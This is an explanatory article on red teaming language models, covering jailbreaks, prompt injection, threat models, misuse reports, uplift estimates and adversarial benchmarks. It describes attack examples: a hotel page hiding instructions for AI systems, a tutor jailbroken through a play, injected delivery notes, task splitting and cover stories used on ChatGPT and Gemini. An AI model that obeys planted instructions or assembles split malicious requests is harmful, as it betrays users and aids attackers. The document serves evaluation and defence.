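# Challenges in red teaming language models: changing attacks, scarce test data and realistic threats

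## What red teaming a language model involves

Red teaming a language model means deliberately attacking it, with the authority of its owner or an evaluator, to find its failures before real adversaries do. The attackers, called the red team, may be employees of the company that built the model, outside specialists, paid members of the public or other language models. The system they attack is the target model, and the measures that protect it are its safeguards. These include training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring user accounts. The team then reports what went wrong and how, so that someone can try to fix it.

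### From war games to chatbots

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the "red" in red teaming to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812. Blue pieces stood for Prussian troops and red pieces for the enemy. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, used the same colours in its Cold War simulations for the US government, with red for the Soviet Union. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) dates red teaming itself to the American exercises of the 1960s.

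Computer security adopted the idea in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency had independent evaluators simulate attacks on classified systems. Cyber red teams now have established practices. They agree on rules of engagement in advance (what they may touch and when they must stop), imitate real groups of attackers, and report flaws through set channels. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) proposed the same treatment for AI systems. It also asked what skills it takes to undermine such a system and how many people have them, which are still open questions.

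Two 2022 papers applied red teaming to large language models, one using models as the attackers and the other using people. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had an attacker model write questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and a classifier marked each reply as offensive or not. Half a million questions drew 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%. The team then trained the attacker model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each offensive reply. This raised the rate above 40% but narrowed the attack to a single weakness, with 78% of the questions now containing the word "invisible".

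For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 crowdworkers to hold open-ended conversations with models of several sizes and try to make them behave badly. The workers produced 38,961 attacks. The researchers chose not to define "harmful" and instead had workers pick the worse of two replies at each turn. About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, so the collection mostly reflects what a small group thought to try. Both teams looked for bad output without setting out to imitate a particular attacker, and whether that is enough to count as red teaming is now disputed.

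### A disputed definition

In October 2023 a US executive order defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) pointed out that this leaves open which flaws to look for, who looks for them, with what resources, and what anyone must do about the results. They compared six exercises from public reports and found goals that ranged from finding specific national security risks to finding "harmful" behaviour in general. They worried that offering such a loosely defined practice as an answer to every safety concern comes close to security theatre.

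In the broad sense, red teaming is an umbrella term for any adversarial probing of a model. *STAR* (2024) uses the term this way, following the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The aim is then coverage, which means identifying as much as possible of what the model might do wrong. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes coverage as the main objective of existing practice, though it acknowledges that the field lacks a coherent theory.

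Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, take the narrow reading, that a red team must emulate an adversary. A real attacker takes the weakest way in, whether through the model or the ordinary software around it, so a team that tests only the model isn't emulating a real attacker. They cite a review of 168 papers in which no AI red team reported a planning or scanning stage, and no cyber red team reported exploiting an AI component. Majumdar and colleagues find even this reading too narrow, and want red teams to question a project before anyone builds it, starting with whether it needs AI at all.

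Practitioners also disagree about what red teaming is. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), staff at outsourcing firms described their job as simulating hackers, but the interviews also included a comparison with internet content moderators. At a December 2024 workshop on AI testing run by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, participants from universities, government and companies generally agreed that red teaming involves adversarial methods (CSET, 2025). According to a footnote in the workshop report, however, some red teamers and researchers think the term now also covers safety testing in which nobody plays the adversary. Participants acknowledged that the field has no best practices, and the report says people often use "red teaming" interchangeably with "capability elicitation", or testing to learn what a model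 can do. At the hacker conference DEF CON a few months earlier, CSET (2024) found that "red teaming" nearly always meant prompting a language model, although most attendees from computer security would still take it to mean breaking into networks.

How much a result matters depends on which meaning of red teaming is used. Suppose testers get a chatbot to write an insulting limerick. That counts as a finding on the broad reading, but on the narrow one they must first say who would want the limerick and whether that person would go to so much trouble for it. Testing on the broad reading catches failures that nobody anticipated, which matters in a product with millions of ordinary users. But it gives little idea of how likely serious harm is, and the narrow reading is better for that because it requires testers to identify who would cause the harm.

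### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Most attacks on language models are either jailbreaks or prompt injections. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) defines a jailbreak as an attack in which the user works against the intent of the model's designer. In a prompt injection, a third party works against the intent of the user.

In a harmless example of a jailbreak, a company sells an AI maths tutor designed to give hints and never final answers. A pupil asks it for a short play in which a teacher reads out the solution to exercise 7, and the tutor writes the play, solution included. In an example of a prompt injection, a traveller asks an assistant to compare three hotels. One hotel's web page contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, for AI systems to rank that hotel first. The assistant follows it, and the traveller, who had no part in the attack,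 may never find out.

Injection works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. The hotel's page and the traveller's request both arrive as text, and nothing in the format marks which one is a command. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, compares this to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases.

Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. NIST uses "direct prompt injection" for some attacks that the user types in, and "indirect" for instructions planted elsewhere. The distinction matters in practice because a company can close a jailbreaker's account, but someone who plants instructions in a web page doesn't need an account.

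### What the attacker can see

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. An attacker with full access to the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can observe the model's internal states and calculate which changes to an input move the output toward what the attacker wants. The attacker can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has this access.

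At the middle level, the attacker sees the model's replies and the probabilities it assigned to each possible next word. Even if the model refuses, the attacker can see whether a rewording made a compliant opening more probable and, if so, continue in that direction. At the lowest level, the attacker sees only text, as an ordinary user of a commercial chatbot does. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares the lowest level to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to inspecting every component.

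Full access is called "white-box" and text-only access "black-box", but names for the middle level vary. Nasr and colleagues count it as a kind of black-box access, while *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls it "grey-box". Keeping the weights secret does not make a model safe. Attackers can develop an attack on an open-weight model and then try it on a closed one, and NIST notes that some of these attacks work on the closed model too. Nasr and colleagues consider current attacks that calculate from the weights unreliable against language models, and generally recommend methods that work on the text itself.

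Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators often get only black-box access to a model, and have days rather than weeks to use it; two of them had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week of testing is a poor guide to what adversaries could do in a year. Deeper access can partly make up for the lack of time, because it can reveal capabilities that prompting alone may miss.

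### One exercise from start to finish

Suppose an online furniture shop hires a red team before launching a customer-service agent. An agent is a language model that acts through tools, and this one can read customers' messages, look up orders and the notes that delivery firms attach to them, and pay refunds of up to £200.

OWASP (2025), a non-profit foundation for software security, published a red teaming guide in January 2025 and a fuller manual in October 2026. The *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) sets out eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping (listing the points where an attacker could get something in), exploitation, persistence (checking whether the attacker's access lasts), impact assessment, reporting and remediation. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* gives a shorter sequence that starts with objectives and scope. These procedures help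 a team avoid skipping steps, but most of the difficulty lies in the judgement each step requires.

The furniture shop's team starts by writing two threat models, each a statement of who the attacker is, what they want, and what skill, access, time and money they have. In the first, a dishonest customer wants a refund for a sofa he has kept. He has one evening and no technical skill, and he sees only the agent's replies. In the second, a fraudster puts instructions in a delivery note to make the agent send her the addresses of other customers. The product has no history of attacks yet, so the team is partly guessing which attackers to include. It won't test for those it leaves out, such as a bored teenager who wants an embarrassing screenshot or an employee with a grudge.

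Next the team decides what to attack. Feffer and colleagues list this among the first questions for planners, along with which version of the model they are testing and what guardrails it already has. Here the target should be the whole agent, including its tools and refund rules, because the model alone cannot issue refunds. Testing the agent takes more setup than testing the model in a chat window, and the supplier may update the model partway through.

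The team then needs base prompts, which are plain harmful requests before any disguise is added, such as asking the model to refund an order that nobody returned or reveal a stranger's address. Good public test sets are scarce, and none is likely to cover requests about sofas, so the team writes forty requests of its own, without being sure that they include the ones that matter.

The attacks run in a sandbox, a closed copy of the shop's systems with invented customers and a payment service that moves no money. If the copy is too tidy, the agent may behave differently than it would in the real shop, especially if the model recognises that it is being tested. Inside the sandbox, the testers try a request, read the refusal and change their approach, and an attacker model does the same faster. Somebody has to decide when to stop, and testers tend to stay with whatever works. Feffer and colleagues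 describe testers with little time who kept probing the same risk area because harmful output came easily there.

A judge, which may be a person, a classifier or another language model, decides which attacks succeeded. Some cases are hard to judge, such as when an agent announces a refund but the payment log shows none, or reveals the town where a stranger lives but not the street. The team should write rules for such cases before it sees the results.

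The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of tested attack goals that the judge counts as achieved within a stated number of attempts. If 12 of 40 goals are achieved within ten attempts each, the ASR is 30%. Lin, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Against The Achilles’ Heel*, note that studies differ mainly in how they decide that an attack has succeeded, so a 30% ASR may not mean the same thing in two studies.

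Sinha and colleagues point out that many of the best-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known cure, and they advise designs that do not rely on the model being secure. So after reading the report, the shop adds two rules in ordinary code instead of training the model to be warier. The agent cannot pay a refund until the warehouse has scanned the returned item, and it can open only the orders of the customer who is logged in. The team runs its forty attacks again, and one succeeds. That 2.5% success rate is less reassuring than it looks, because the team devised those attacks against the old agent. A proper retest needs adaptive attacks, which the team changes to target the new defence, for example by having a customer send back an empty box. This may cost nearly as much as the first round.

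### Why ordinary software testing does not carry over

The shop's old refund form was easier to test than a language model. It had a few fields, the tester could try the values at the edge of each, and a bug was usually an isolated mistake that a programmer could correct. Sinha and colleagues would not overstate the contrast, since ordinary computing systems also have opaque components and a few flaws that nobody can patch. But both are normal in language models, which also differ from ordinary software in other ways.

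One difficulty is that there are too many possible inputs to test. Lin and colleagues describe attacking a language model as a search through an exponentially large space. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write, there are about 10^94 possible messages of just twenty tokens. Most are gibberish, but the rest are still far too many to try. Testers also cannot safely assume that a model will treat similar messages alike, because a small change in wording can change its behaviour greatly. A red team can therefore prove that a weakness exists, as CSET puts it, but cannot guarantee that there are none.

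The same message can also get different answers, since models usually choose each token partly at random. If a prompt brings out a failure 2% of the time, ten tries will miss it about 82% of the time, and a hundred tries will still miss it about 13% of the time. The organisers of a 2024 red-teaming contest at DEF CON therefore required entrants to show that their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad output, not just that they had done so once, according to CSET.

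Red teamers also have to decide what counts as harm, and they often can't tell from the text of a reply alone. A model that reads out a customer's address is being helpful if that customer asked for it, but breaches their privacy if someone else did. Similarly, CSET points out that how much a model helps an intruder depends on what the intruder already knows, how they use the model, and what network they are attacking, and a test of the model alone leaves out the network. Ganguli and colleagues let their crowdworkers judge what was harmful. The DEF CON organisers defined a flaw as any behaviour that significantly violated the model card, the document that describes how the model and its guardrails should behave. This gives judges something to check against, but a harm that the developer forgot to include may not count as a flaw.

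## Choosing which attackers to imitate

A reply that is harmless to give one person can be dangerous to give another, so a red team has to decide whom it is imitating before it can say what would count as a failure. It describes that attacker in a threat model. The furniture shop's team wrote two short threat models. A fuller one covers the attacker's goal, skill, access, time, money and fear of detection.

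Each part of the attacker's description needs to be specific enough to rule something out. "A motivated attacker with moderate resources" could be almost anyone. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a novice with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000, and counts an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. A red team working from that description may buy a jailbreak on the black market but may not pay for a laboratory and its staff.

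The table compares that novice with three other attackers. Apart from the novice's skill, budget and minimum time, the entries are illustrative.

| | Curious user | Fraudster | Novice seeking a weapon | State hacking group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | See what the model will say | Take money from many victims | Cause large-scale harm once | Steal secrets from chosen targets |
| Skill | None needed | Good at deceiving people | Little or none in the field | Expert |
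| Access | One ordinary account | Many accounts, several models | A few accounts, published jailbreaks | Stolen accounts, its own tools and models |
| Time | An evening | Months, as a job | More than two weeks | Years |
| Money | A subscription | Whatever still leaves a profit | Under $30,000 | A government budget |
| Fear of detection | Slight | Treats bans as a business cost | High, since police could end the attempt | Hides the operation but can replace accounts |

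Each column calls for a different test. A fraudster needs volume, so whether the model will write thousands of deceptive messages matters more than whether it will write one. In August 2026 TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* described a network in Poipet, Cambodia, that used ChatGPT for romance fraud, fake investments and bogus police scams. A single message from a romance fraud may look like an ordinary love letter. Curious users do little damage themselves, but Clymer and colleagues point out that people with no plan to misuse a model may still find jailbreaks and share them with people who do plan to misuse it.

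Testers can't easily imitate an attacker's fear of detection, because they have nothing to fear from being caught. If the developer bans their accounts, they spend the exercise opening new ones, but without bans they have no reason to be careful. Clymer and colleagues suggest telling testers when they would have lost an account and adding the time needed to open another to their score. A separate team measures that time, including how long it takes to get past the identity checks.

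### Evidence of real misuse

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all publish reports on the misuse they find. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 67% used Anthropic's model, Claude, to develop malware, and 65% to disguise files or code. Only 6.5% used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from one compromised machine to others on the network.

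Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score, based on the attacker's profile, the model's contribution, and the actual or possible damage. The share of accounts scoring medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, although better detection may explain part of the rise. Technical skill was a poor guide to risk, with a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score.

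Threat models tend to treat skill as a measure of danger, which is a problem if attackers can use AI in place of skill. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a political hacker with stolen credentials, several profit-seeking criminals and a state spy. Each kept up a campaign against multiple victims that would have taken many skilled people a year earlier. The Russian espionage operation had AI agents check whether security products could detect its malware, then rewrite the malware until the products no longer detected it.

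By contrast, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found no evidence that the company's models had given attackers new offensive capabilities. Attackers were mostly fitting AI into work they already did. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described the first zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw unknown to the software's maker) that the group believed criminals had developed with AI, though probably not with Google's own model. The group also found that attackers most often use language models as everyone else does, for research and troubleshooting.

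These findings are less contradictory than they look. OpenAI asked whether attackers could do anything new, while Anthropic measures speed, scale and depth. A lone criminal who does familiar things as fast as a team is a serious development by Anthropic's measure. Models also improved in the months between the two reports. And Anthropic chose notable cases, which it warned "aren't typical misuse".

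### How real attackers differ from the ones in tests

In a common test, the tester starts with a plainly harmful request and disguises it until the model answers. Real attackers often don't need the disguise, because they never make the harmful request. OpenAI describes a Russian-speaking malware developer whose direct requests ChatGPT refused. The developer then asked for separate pieces of code, each with legitimate uses, and probably put them together elsewhere. A group of Korean-language accounts divided the work, with each account apparently keeping to a single job. Some Chinese-language users asked ChatGPT how they might automate further work with DeepSeek, another company's model. A judge who reads one reply at a time, from one account and one model, could mark many of these replies as good behaviour.

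Attackers also pose as people with a good reason to ask. Google (2025) reported that some claimed to be students or researchers, and in 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group saw a hacking group tell Gemini to act as a security expert auditing a device. Such a claim is easy to make and harder to filter than a string of odd characters, because thousands of real auditors write much the same thing.

Tests can also get the attacker's access wrong. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes services that register accounts automatically and rotate through free trials, so a ban may barely slow the attacker. Anthropic found criminals who used one victim's stolen access key for about three weeks. Of the accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, 80% misused Claude Code, a coding agent, so a test in a chat window imitates them poorly. According to a later edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's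 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), attackers were increasingly moving from basic prompting to autonomous multi-agent systems by November 2026.

Sometimes the model is only a small part of the operation. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes a fake research centre that Russian operatives used to spread propaganda in Latin America. The centre recruited local people who apparently didn't know whom they worked for and who seem to have produced much of its published research themselves. If ChatGPT had refused every request, the operatives would not have had their forged documents, but they could still have run the centre.

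In a more realistic exercise, testers would try to obtain a finished product rather than an answer to a forbidden question. They could use several accounts and other companies' models, and the judge would assess what they had assembled by the end. This exercise would cost more, and its results would be harder to interpret because some of the finished product would be the testers' own work.

All this evidence comes from misuse that the companies detected, and an attacker who splits a task skilfully is harder to detect than one who asks for ransomware by name. Guru and colleagues also included only accounts with enough detail to classify, and OpenAI says it cannot verify what attackers did outside its platform. No company can watch what people do with a downloaded model on their own computers. The reports can therefore show that a kind of attack happens, but not how common it is. A red team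 can use them to add attackers to its list, but it shouldn't remove attackers just because the reports don't mention them.

### Requests that attackers and defenders share

Much of what attackers ask for is dual-use, meaning it also has legitimate uses. For instance, network administrators run port scanners to find open entry points and decide which to close, while intruders run the same programs to find a way in.

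Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, describe how Scale AI, which sells such testing to AI developers and other clients, deals with this. In September 2026 they ran 1,849 human-written prompts against six models. The prompts covered eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A language-model judge recorded a violation when a reply was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The worst model, which was open-weight, produced violations on 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%.

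Oathout and colleagues conclude that a closed model protects nobody by refusing to explain a port scanner, since a developer who asks gets no help and an attacker switches to a more permissive model. The argument is convincing for basic requests but weaker for advanced ones, because open-weight models are less capable than closed ones. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If only the newest closed models can help with an attack, a refusal may delay the attacker by some months.

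The 1% figure comes from single-message prompts, so it doesn't cover attackers who split a job across a conversation, although Oathout and colleagues name this as a common habit and advise testing models as coding agents. A model could also get a low violation rate by refusing everything to do with security. Oathout and colleagues count refusing a legitimate request as a failure, but the violation rate doesn't measure these refusals.

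Their graders first score what the user asked for, from the prompt alone. They then score how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to supply. For example, someone who gets an explanation of an attack still has to write the code and find a target, while someone who gets working code only has to find a target. The graders score the request before reading the reply because the same question looks more malicious when the answer is dangerous than when it is innocuous.

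The seriousness of a finding depends on both scores. If the model supplies a working scanner, the finding is medium when the user wanted to check their own code and critical when the user named a target. Graders score a conversation with several turns as a whole, so three partial answers that add up to a tool count as supplying the tool. They also ignore cover stories and score what the user requested.

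It makes sense for a grader to ignore cover stories they can't check, but they then treat an honest penetration tester and an impostor alike. Guru and colleagues say Anthropic tries to separate the two outside the conversation, by routing riskier dual-use work through a verification programme for defenders. A red team for that system would also need to include attackers who steal or fake a verified identity in its threat model.

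### From a bypassed safeguard to harm in the world

A red team that gets a forbidden answer has shown that a safeguard can fail, but not that anyone would be worse off. The answer may be wrong, available in a library, or useless without years of practice. A model's uplift is how much it helps an attacker compared with the attacker's other options.

Researchers can estimate uplift by recruiting people who match the threat model, such as novices in biology, and randomly assigning them to two groups. Both groups can use the internet, but only one gets the model. Everyone attempts the same task, usually a safe stand-in for the dangerous one, and graders mark the results without knowing who had the model. Suppose each group has 50 people, and 12 succeed with the model and 8 without it. The apparent uplift is eight percentage points, but a gap of that size could easily arise by chance in groups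 this small.

Even in a large trial, volunteers don't have the motive or the months of time that a real attacker might have, and success at the stand-in task may not carry over to the real one. Some participants also use the model badly, which makes it look less helpful than it would be to someone more practised. A finding of no uplift applies only to the model the researchers tested, with the tools it had at the time.

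The results of this work affect what a developer has to show. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes an inability case, which argues that the model can't give dangerous help, from a control case, which argues that safeguards prevent people from getting that help. If an inability case holds, the strength of the safeguards matters much less.

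Clymer and colleagues work through the control case for a hypothetical developer. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents one route to disaster. Red teamers then try to get the model to answer them, and the developer plots how many requests each red teamer has got answered against the hours spent evading safeguards. Each reply gets a score from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. The developer adds the delay that bans would have caused and combines the curves.

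The next step turns hours into expected damage:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the damage from each success. The function *f(t)* describes how long people are prepared to spend on an attempt, and *p(t)* is the chance of success after time *t*. The integral averages that chance over patient and impatient attackers. The developer calculates the risk without the model and again with the safeguarded model, and the difference is the uplift.

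The safeguards enter the calculation through *p(t)*. Suppose an attacker who makes five requests a day to an unprotected model would reach a 5% chance of success after 100 requests, or 20 days. If getting those 100 requests past the safeguards takes another 10 days, the attacker reaches 5% after 30 days, and some attackers will have given up by then.

An invented example shows why those hours matter. In one year, 1,000 people want to use a model to cause the same serious harm. Of these, 600 would spend ten minutes getting past its safeguards, but only 40 would spend seven hours. Each person who gets past them has a 1% chance of causing the harm, and each person who gives up tries other means, which have a 0.2% chance of working. The expected number of people who cause the harm is 2 without the model, 6.8 with a ten-minute barrier and 2.32 with a seven-hour barrier. The longer barrier therefore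 cuts the number added by the model by 93%, from 4.8 to 0.32. A red team that reported only whether it got past the safeguards would report the same result for both barriers.

The answer depends heavily on assumptions that nobody can check very well. If the 40 most persistent people are also the most capable, with a 10% chance of success with the model and 2% without it, the longer barrier cuts the extra successes from 7.68 to 3.2, a fall of only 58%. The answer also depends on whether attackers spend the seven hours once or every time. A universal jailbreak, which works for many requests of a kind, takes seven hours in total, which is little for someone already spending weeks on an attempt. If each of 30 requests needs its own jailbreak, the attacker needs 210 hours, or more than five working weeks.

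If one of the 40 posts a universal jailbreak online, the barrier may fall to ten minutes for everyone. Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden failure of this kind. With their example numbers, risk took three months to cross the developer's limit because attempts take a long time, so a developer who responded within one month would be quick enough. They say the method is hard to apply to faster attacks. ITPro's *‘We can assume that all threat actors are using AI’* describes one from 2026, in which attackers used AI agents to break into a cloud system and then plan, build and run a mass theft of login details in under six hours.

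Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model and acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false. One is that the language model affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. Another is that attackers make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards. The red team measures the time needed for evasion, but the number of attempts, attackers' patience and the damage from a success all come from expert judgement, so the final figure is much less certain than the measured time. The calculation is still useful because it makes people write down their guesses, which others can then dispute.

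### The strongest attacker or the likeliest

The argument for testing against the strongest conceivable attacker is that if that attacker fails, everyone else will too. Methods also spread, so a novice may be able to copy in minutes what took an expert weeks to discover. And past misuse is a poor guide to what people will do with a more capable model. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reports a trend that makes past attackers an especially poor guide to future ones.

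An attacker with unlimited time and money will probably defeat any safeguard that still lets people use the model. A test against that attacker can't distinguish a safeguard that takes ten minutes to break from one that takes seven hours. It may also lead a developer to make the model refuse so many requests that security staff can't do their jobs, while a state hacking group carries on with its own tools. Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations with too many pessimistic assumptions risk "crying wolf".

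Testing against the most likely attackers directs effort to damage that is already happening, and it fits the view of Sinha and colleagues that red teams should emulate real adversaries. However, it can miss rare disasters. Suppose a type of fraud costs £1,000 each time and happens 10,000 times a year, which adds up to £10 million a year. An attack that would cost £50 billion and has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year has an expected cost of £50 million a year. This larger risk would probably never appear in threat reports, which would be full of the fraud.

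Attackers differ in their methods as well as their strength, which also weakens the case for imitating only the strongest. An expert jailbreaker may spend days on a strange input that defeats a filter and never think to open six accounts and make an ordinary request from each, as a fraudster might. A model that withstands the expert could therefore still help the fraudster.

Clymer and colleagues combine the two approaches by choosing a plausible attacker, the novice, and giving the red team advantages over that attacker. Testers are better at evading safeguards than the average novice, have at least the same resources and information, and can tackle the easiest requests first, whereas a real novice would need answers in a useful order. If these testers need a long time, real novices should need longer. This approach seems right for rare, catastrophic harms, where underestimating the attacker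 is worse than overestimating them. For fraud, where attackers are numerous and their methods are partly known, a developer will probably learn more by imitating them closely.

### Harm without an attacker

A threat model built around malicious people can overlook harm to everyone else. Someone who isn't attacking the model may ask whether two medicines are safe together and get a wrong answer. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it for scams. If ChatGPT tells one of those people that a fraudulent investment is genuine, they may lose their savings, and a red team imitating the scammer would not find the error. Guru and colleagues describe an inexperienced user who experiments with a coding agent and accidentally produces a self-spreading attack program. They add the parts of their risk score instead of multiplying them, partly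 so that a lack of bad intent doesn't reduce the total to zero.

Someone who favours the narrow meaning of red teaming can reply that red teaming is the wrong tool for most of these harms. A developer can look for failures in ordinary use by sampling real conversations or asking typical questions, and can count how often they occur. Attackers search for rare failures that such a sample would miss, and finding those first takes a similar search. This division of labour is fair as long as someone also tests ordinary use. If a developer's main evidence of safety is its red-team results, the objection to the narrow meaning still holds, and the team should at least add to its threat models a user who has no hostile goal or technical skill and tends to believe what the model says.

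## What existing adversarial datasets measure

A team that knows whom it is imitating still needs base prompts, and good ones are slow to write, so many researchers start from a dataset that someone else has published. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced AdvBench, one of the most popular. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a much larger dataset in the same month. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) and *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) added two more in February 2024. Golchin and Wetter (2026) report in *Intent Laundering* that more than 5,700 papers cite AdvBench, HarmBench or their main derivatives.

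| | AdvBench | BeaverTails | HarmBench | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 520 harmful requests | 16,851 prompts, with 99,734 question-and-answer pairs | 510 behaviours | 313 prompts |
| Origin of the prompts | A language model, working from 50 human examples | Mostly earlier red-teaming conversations | The researchers, guided by company policies | 70% new, the rest from older sets |
| What counts as harmful | What most safety-trained models refuse | A pair that carries risk in any of 14 categories | What breaks laws or widely held norms | What five providers forbid and current models refuse |
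| Original purpose | Testing one kind of attack | Training models and filters | Comparing attacks and defences | Measuring whether jailbreaks yield useful answers |

### How the four sets were made

Researchers created AdvBench while developing an attack. They were looking for a single string that would make a model comply with any harmful request it was attached to, and they needed many requests to test it on. They wrote 50, showed five at a time to a model without safety training, and had it write ten more in each round. They chose requests that most models already refused, saying they did not want to open a debate about what models should refuse, and they expected to update the set as those refusals changed.

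Ji and colleagues built BeaverTails for training, so it contains answers as well as questions. They took questions mainly from the conversations that Ganguli and colleagues had collected from crowdworkers, and had a small model answer them. More than 70 annotators then labelled the question-answer pairs. A pair with a question about a crime counts as safe if the answer removes the risk. The often-quoted figure of 333,963 pairs includes each pair about three times, once for each annotator who labelled it. Ji and colleagues kept only the opening question of each conversation, which excluded any attack that built up over several messages.

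Mazeika and colleagues built HarmBench by using GPT-4 to summarise the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, then writing behaviours by hand, guided by the summary. They modelled 200 "standard" behaviours on AdvBench and a 2023 competition dataset. Another 100 concern copyright, and 110 include an image. The remaining 100 are "contextual" behaviours, which come with specific background. One consists of a profile of an invented voter and a request for a personalised email alleging electoral fraud. A model that writes this email gives the user something a search engine couldn't.

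Souly and colleagues limited StrongREJECT to prompts that a person with internet access could answer well in an hour or less, so that a judge could check the answers. This limit also made it safe to publish models' replies. However, a high score shows only that a safeguard failed. It reveals almost nothing about uplift, because an attacker could have found the same information in an hour.

### How old choices spread

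Later datasets reuse these prompts. Of the 100 harmful behaviours in *JailbreakBench* (2024), 18 come from AdvBench and 27 from HarmBench and the competition set that preceded it. *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (2025) describes AdvBench-M, which sorts AdvBench's requests into eight categories and pairs them with pictures to test models that accept images. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) takes its examples of harmful knowledge from AdvBench, and *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) still presents HarmBench as a standardised benchmark.

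A rule of thumb from 2023, that a request is harmful if current models refuse it, still affects what researchers test. The rule made sense for testing attacks, since nobody needs an attack to get an answer that a model gives freely. But it is circular as a definition of harm, and it would have excluded dangerous requests that models in 2023 readily answered.

For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (CHI 2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who work with red-teaming datasets. Twelve had created their own data and ten had reused existing data. Some of those who reused data said little else was available when they began. Others chose a dataset because earlier papers had used it and they wanted a fair comparison. That is a good reason for any one researcher, but every paper that reuses an old dataset for comparison makes it harder for later researchers to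 stop using it.

People who reused data generally adopted its definition of harm. One participant used an existing classifier to identify offensive replies and described the definition of toxicity as "inherited" from the classifier's paper. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that participants rarely challenged such definitions, though some objected to particular labels. One removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench because they didn't fit his understanding of copyright violation. Another sampled mostly requests for illegal suggestions because he considered fake news about celebrities less severe. Anyone who reused his sample would also adopt that judgement, probably without knowing about it.

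Creating new data involves similar judgements. One participant, who was building a dataset about stigmas, asked people and read papers, then kept only those that seemed reasonable to his team and to people living in the United States. Another couldn't decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law differed between his home country and the one he worked in.

Nineteen of the 22 participants worked on single-turn prompts, in which the attacker sends one message and the judge reads one reply. The other three studied longer conversations. Single-turn prompts are a poor match for attackers who split a job into innocent-looking pieces, as the malware developer in OpenAI's report did. Twenty participants thought of red teaming as a search through a vast space of possible prompts, which encourages them to count successes and pay less attention to who would be harmed.

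None of the 22 participants had worked with experts outside computer science on red teaming, although one had worked with biologists on drug discovery. One participant thought such help was necessary because only a professional can tell whether instructions for making a poisonous gas are accurate.

The sample was small and mostly academic. Fifteen participants were doctoral students, only three came from industry, and all had a background in computer science. The interviewers found them through public datasets and papers, and excluded work on images, code and security exploits. Private red teams at AI companies may well employ chemists and test long conversations, but the interviewers would not have found those teams this way. They also deliberately invited people who create data and people who reuse it evenly, so the split between the two groups doesn't show how common reuse is.

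A larger review suggests that the narrowness isn't limited to these 22 people. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) examined 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only for risks that their makers had defined in advance, for example with fixed prompts.

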